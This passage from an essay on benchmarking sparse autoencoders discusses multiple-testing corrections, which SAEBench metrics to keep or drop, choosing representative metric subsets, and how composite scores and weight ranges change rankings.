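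The correction depends on which tests are grouped together. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, applies Holm's method separately to the three metrics of a competition and to the 78 pairs of models on a metric. This grouping keeps the thresholds from becoming too strict, but stricter thresholds always make real differences harder to detect. With five runs of each SAE, the lead needed to pass the first step of Holm's method is about 1.6 times the usual lead when there are eight metrics, and about twice the usual lead when there are 34.

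Fixed settings are the simplest defense, because authors can't choose them after seeing the results. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, the average simulation score for the same language model ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus. An author who picked the best corpus and compared the result with a rival's published score could gain 0.14 without improving anything. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum reporting checklist and a stability check for automated interpretability. At the least, papers should state the corpus, how they drew the examples, and which language models wrote and judged the descriptions.

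### Which metrics to keep

A shorter profile has fewer false leads and is easier to read. Chanin ends the audit with advice on which metrics to report by default and which to avoid:

| Metric | Advice | Main reason | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Keep | Separates SAEs best | Doesn't test whether latents make sense to people |
| sae-probes | Keep | Repeatable, and separates different designs | Tests only the encoder |
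| Sparse probing | Keep | Tracks the true features in synthetic data | Mostly training-seed noise among similar SAEs |
| RAVEL | Keep | Highly repeatable | Works only on Gemma-2-2B |
| Automated interpretability | Keep | Repeatable, and improves with training | Barely separates different designs |
| SCR | Drop | Rewards worse dictionaries when it switches off many latents | Measures a task some users care about |
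| TPP | Drop | Unrelated to the true features with ten latents | Same as for SCR |
| RAVEL's cause and isolation | Drop | Noise as large as the differences between designs | Needed to interpret their mean |

The case against SCR and TPP as measures of general quality is strong, but some of the other advice is debatable. Chanin keeps automated interpretability even though its signal-to-noise ratio is in the range that the audit compares to a coin flip. Keeping it makes sense as a check on whether latents are understandable at all, but small score differences between designs are weak evidence that one is better. Sparse probing and sae-probes are two versions of one test, and I would keep only sae-probes for new work.

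Dropping cause and isolation from rankings is reasonable, but removing them from the profile is a mistake. Without them, readers can't tell an edit that does nothing, which has a mean of 0.5, from one that works moderately well.

Dropping SCR and TPP also leaves the shorter list with only one test that edits the model, RAVEL. For SAEs on GPT-2 or Llama, where RAVEL doesn't run, the list has only reconstruction and three metrics that ignore the decoder. Anyone who wants to edit those models would have to add their own test.

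The advice also affects existing conclusions. Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics, but two of those were SCR and TPP, and their lead on sparse probing was already doubtful. The remaining evidence for them is mostly RAVEL and absorption, and Chanin did not audit absorption.

### Choosing a small representative set

One can also choose metrics by how well they represent the full set. Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Metritocracy*, treat this as a problem of fair representation, like choosing a committee. For a given group size $g$, they require that if at least $\ell g$ of all the metrics rank a tool among the top $r$, then at least $\ell$ of the chosen metrics do too, for every tool and every $r$. With 100 metrics and $g = 10$, a tool that comes first on 23 metrics must come first on at least two of the chosen metrics.

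For Chanin's 34 scores and $g = 10$, any such selection must include at least three of them. Procaccia and colleagues give a fast algorithm that never selects many more than the minimum when there are few tools to compare.

They also study a stricter condition, which requires that the share of chosen metrics ranking a tool in the top $r$ differ from the share in the full set by at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case, meeting it requires on the order of $\log(m)/\epsilon^2$ metrics for $m$ tools. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is over a hundred metrics, so the guarantee is useful for collections with hundreds of tests but not for SAEBench.

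A representative set has the same faults as the collection it represents. SCR and TPP make up 14 of the 34 scores, so a selection that mirrors the whole would tend to include them despite their problems. Bad metrics therefore have to be removed before the set is chosen. Procaccia and colleagues let users require that particular groups of metrics be represented, which would at least ensure that reconstruction and interpretability both appear.

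Reporting fewer benchmarks isn't always better. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected published scores for language models on 148 benchmarks and tested whether a curated set of ten could replace them. It fitted an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which puts easy and hard ones on a single scale of ability, and then predicted how models rank on benchmarks left out of the fit. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.804 for the curated set and 0.839 for the full collection. With plain averages of standardized scores, the full collection's advantage was only 0.008, which could be chance.

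A larger collection also gives more weight to topics with many similar benchmarks. Lin and Lin reduce this effect by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved 0.63 places on average, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. However, the correction did not noticeably improve the predictions.

I doubt their main result carries over to SAEs. Language-model benchmarks agree well enough that adding more of them gives information about a shared ability, but metrics for similar SAEs hardly agree, and some may have the wrong sign.

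### Between a profile and a single score

A benchmark can merge some numbers into sub-scores without merging all of them, as SAEBench does with RAVEL's mean. Averaging the five settings of sae-probes would shorten the profile without mixing different abilities.

BetterBench takes this approach to rating benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues give each criterion 0, 5, 10 or 15 points and average the points within each stage of a benchmark's life cycle, such as design or maintenance. They combine three of the stages into a usability score and keep design separate. Even a sub-score can hide failures. They consider an average of 10 reasonably good, but a benchmark could average 10 across the 14 design criteria with nine 15s, one 5 and four zeros. The zeros could include the criteria for floors, ceilings and random performance.

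A score designed for a specific use can combine different abilities, because the weights can be chosen to suit that use. A score for a team that monitors a model for certain topics might combine sae-probes with automated interpretability. A score for a team that edits models might rank SAEs by RAVEL, including only those that lose little in reconstruction. Each score should be named after its use so that nobody mistakes it for a measure of general quality.

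If a benchmark does publish a general composite, it should also publish the components and show how much the ranking depends on how the composite is built. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) recommend this in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). An uncertainty analysis varies the normalization, the weights and the combining rule, and records how the ranks change. A sensitivity analysis then identifies which of these choices matters most. The handbook also advises returning to the components to show what produced a good or bad total.

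A benchmark can state a range of weights instead of a single set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) formalizes this as a weight family, the collection of weights that users may request when comparing models. A family with only one set of weights gives an ordinary composite. If the family contains every possible set, one SAE beats another under all of them only if it is at least as good on every metric, as with Pareto fronts. A smaller family can give a clear winner in more comparisons.

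Take the two Gemma Scope SAEs again, with RAVEL, automated interpretability and sparse probing with five latents. Dividing each gap by the metric's range from floor to ceiling, with the random SAE as the floor and 0.87 as RAVEL's ceiling, gives the 65k SAE a lead of

$$0.017\,w_{\text{RAVEL}} + 0.062\,w_{\text{interp}} - 0.074\,w_{\text{probing}}.$$

At equal weights, the 65k SAE leads by 0.002, which is about half the standard deviation of that difference. If each weight can vary between 20% and 50%, the lead runs from −0.020 to +0.021. The lead is linear in the weights, so these extremes fall at the six corners of the range, where the weights are 50%, 30% and 20% in some order. Because the range includes both signs, neither SAE ranks first for every choice of weights in it. If the other two metrics share the remaining weight equally, the 65k SAE ranks first as long as probing has less than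 about 35%. The trained 16k SAE, by contrast, beats the random one on all three metrics, so it ranks higher under any choice of weights.

The cutoff for probing's weight also depends on the normalization. It is 43% for raw scores and 50% for min-max scaling over the pair. But at equal weights the 65k SAE ranks first under all three methods, so a modest change in the weights matters more here than the choice among these normalizations. When the composite included SCR instead of sparse probing, changing the normalization alone reversed the ranking at equal weights.
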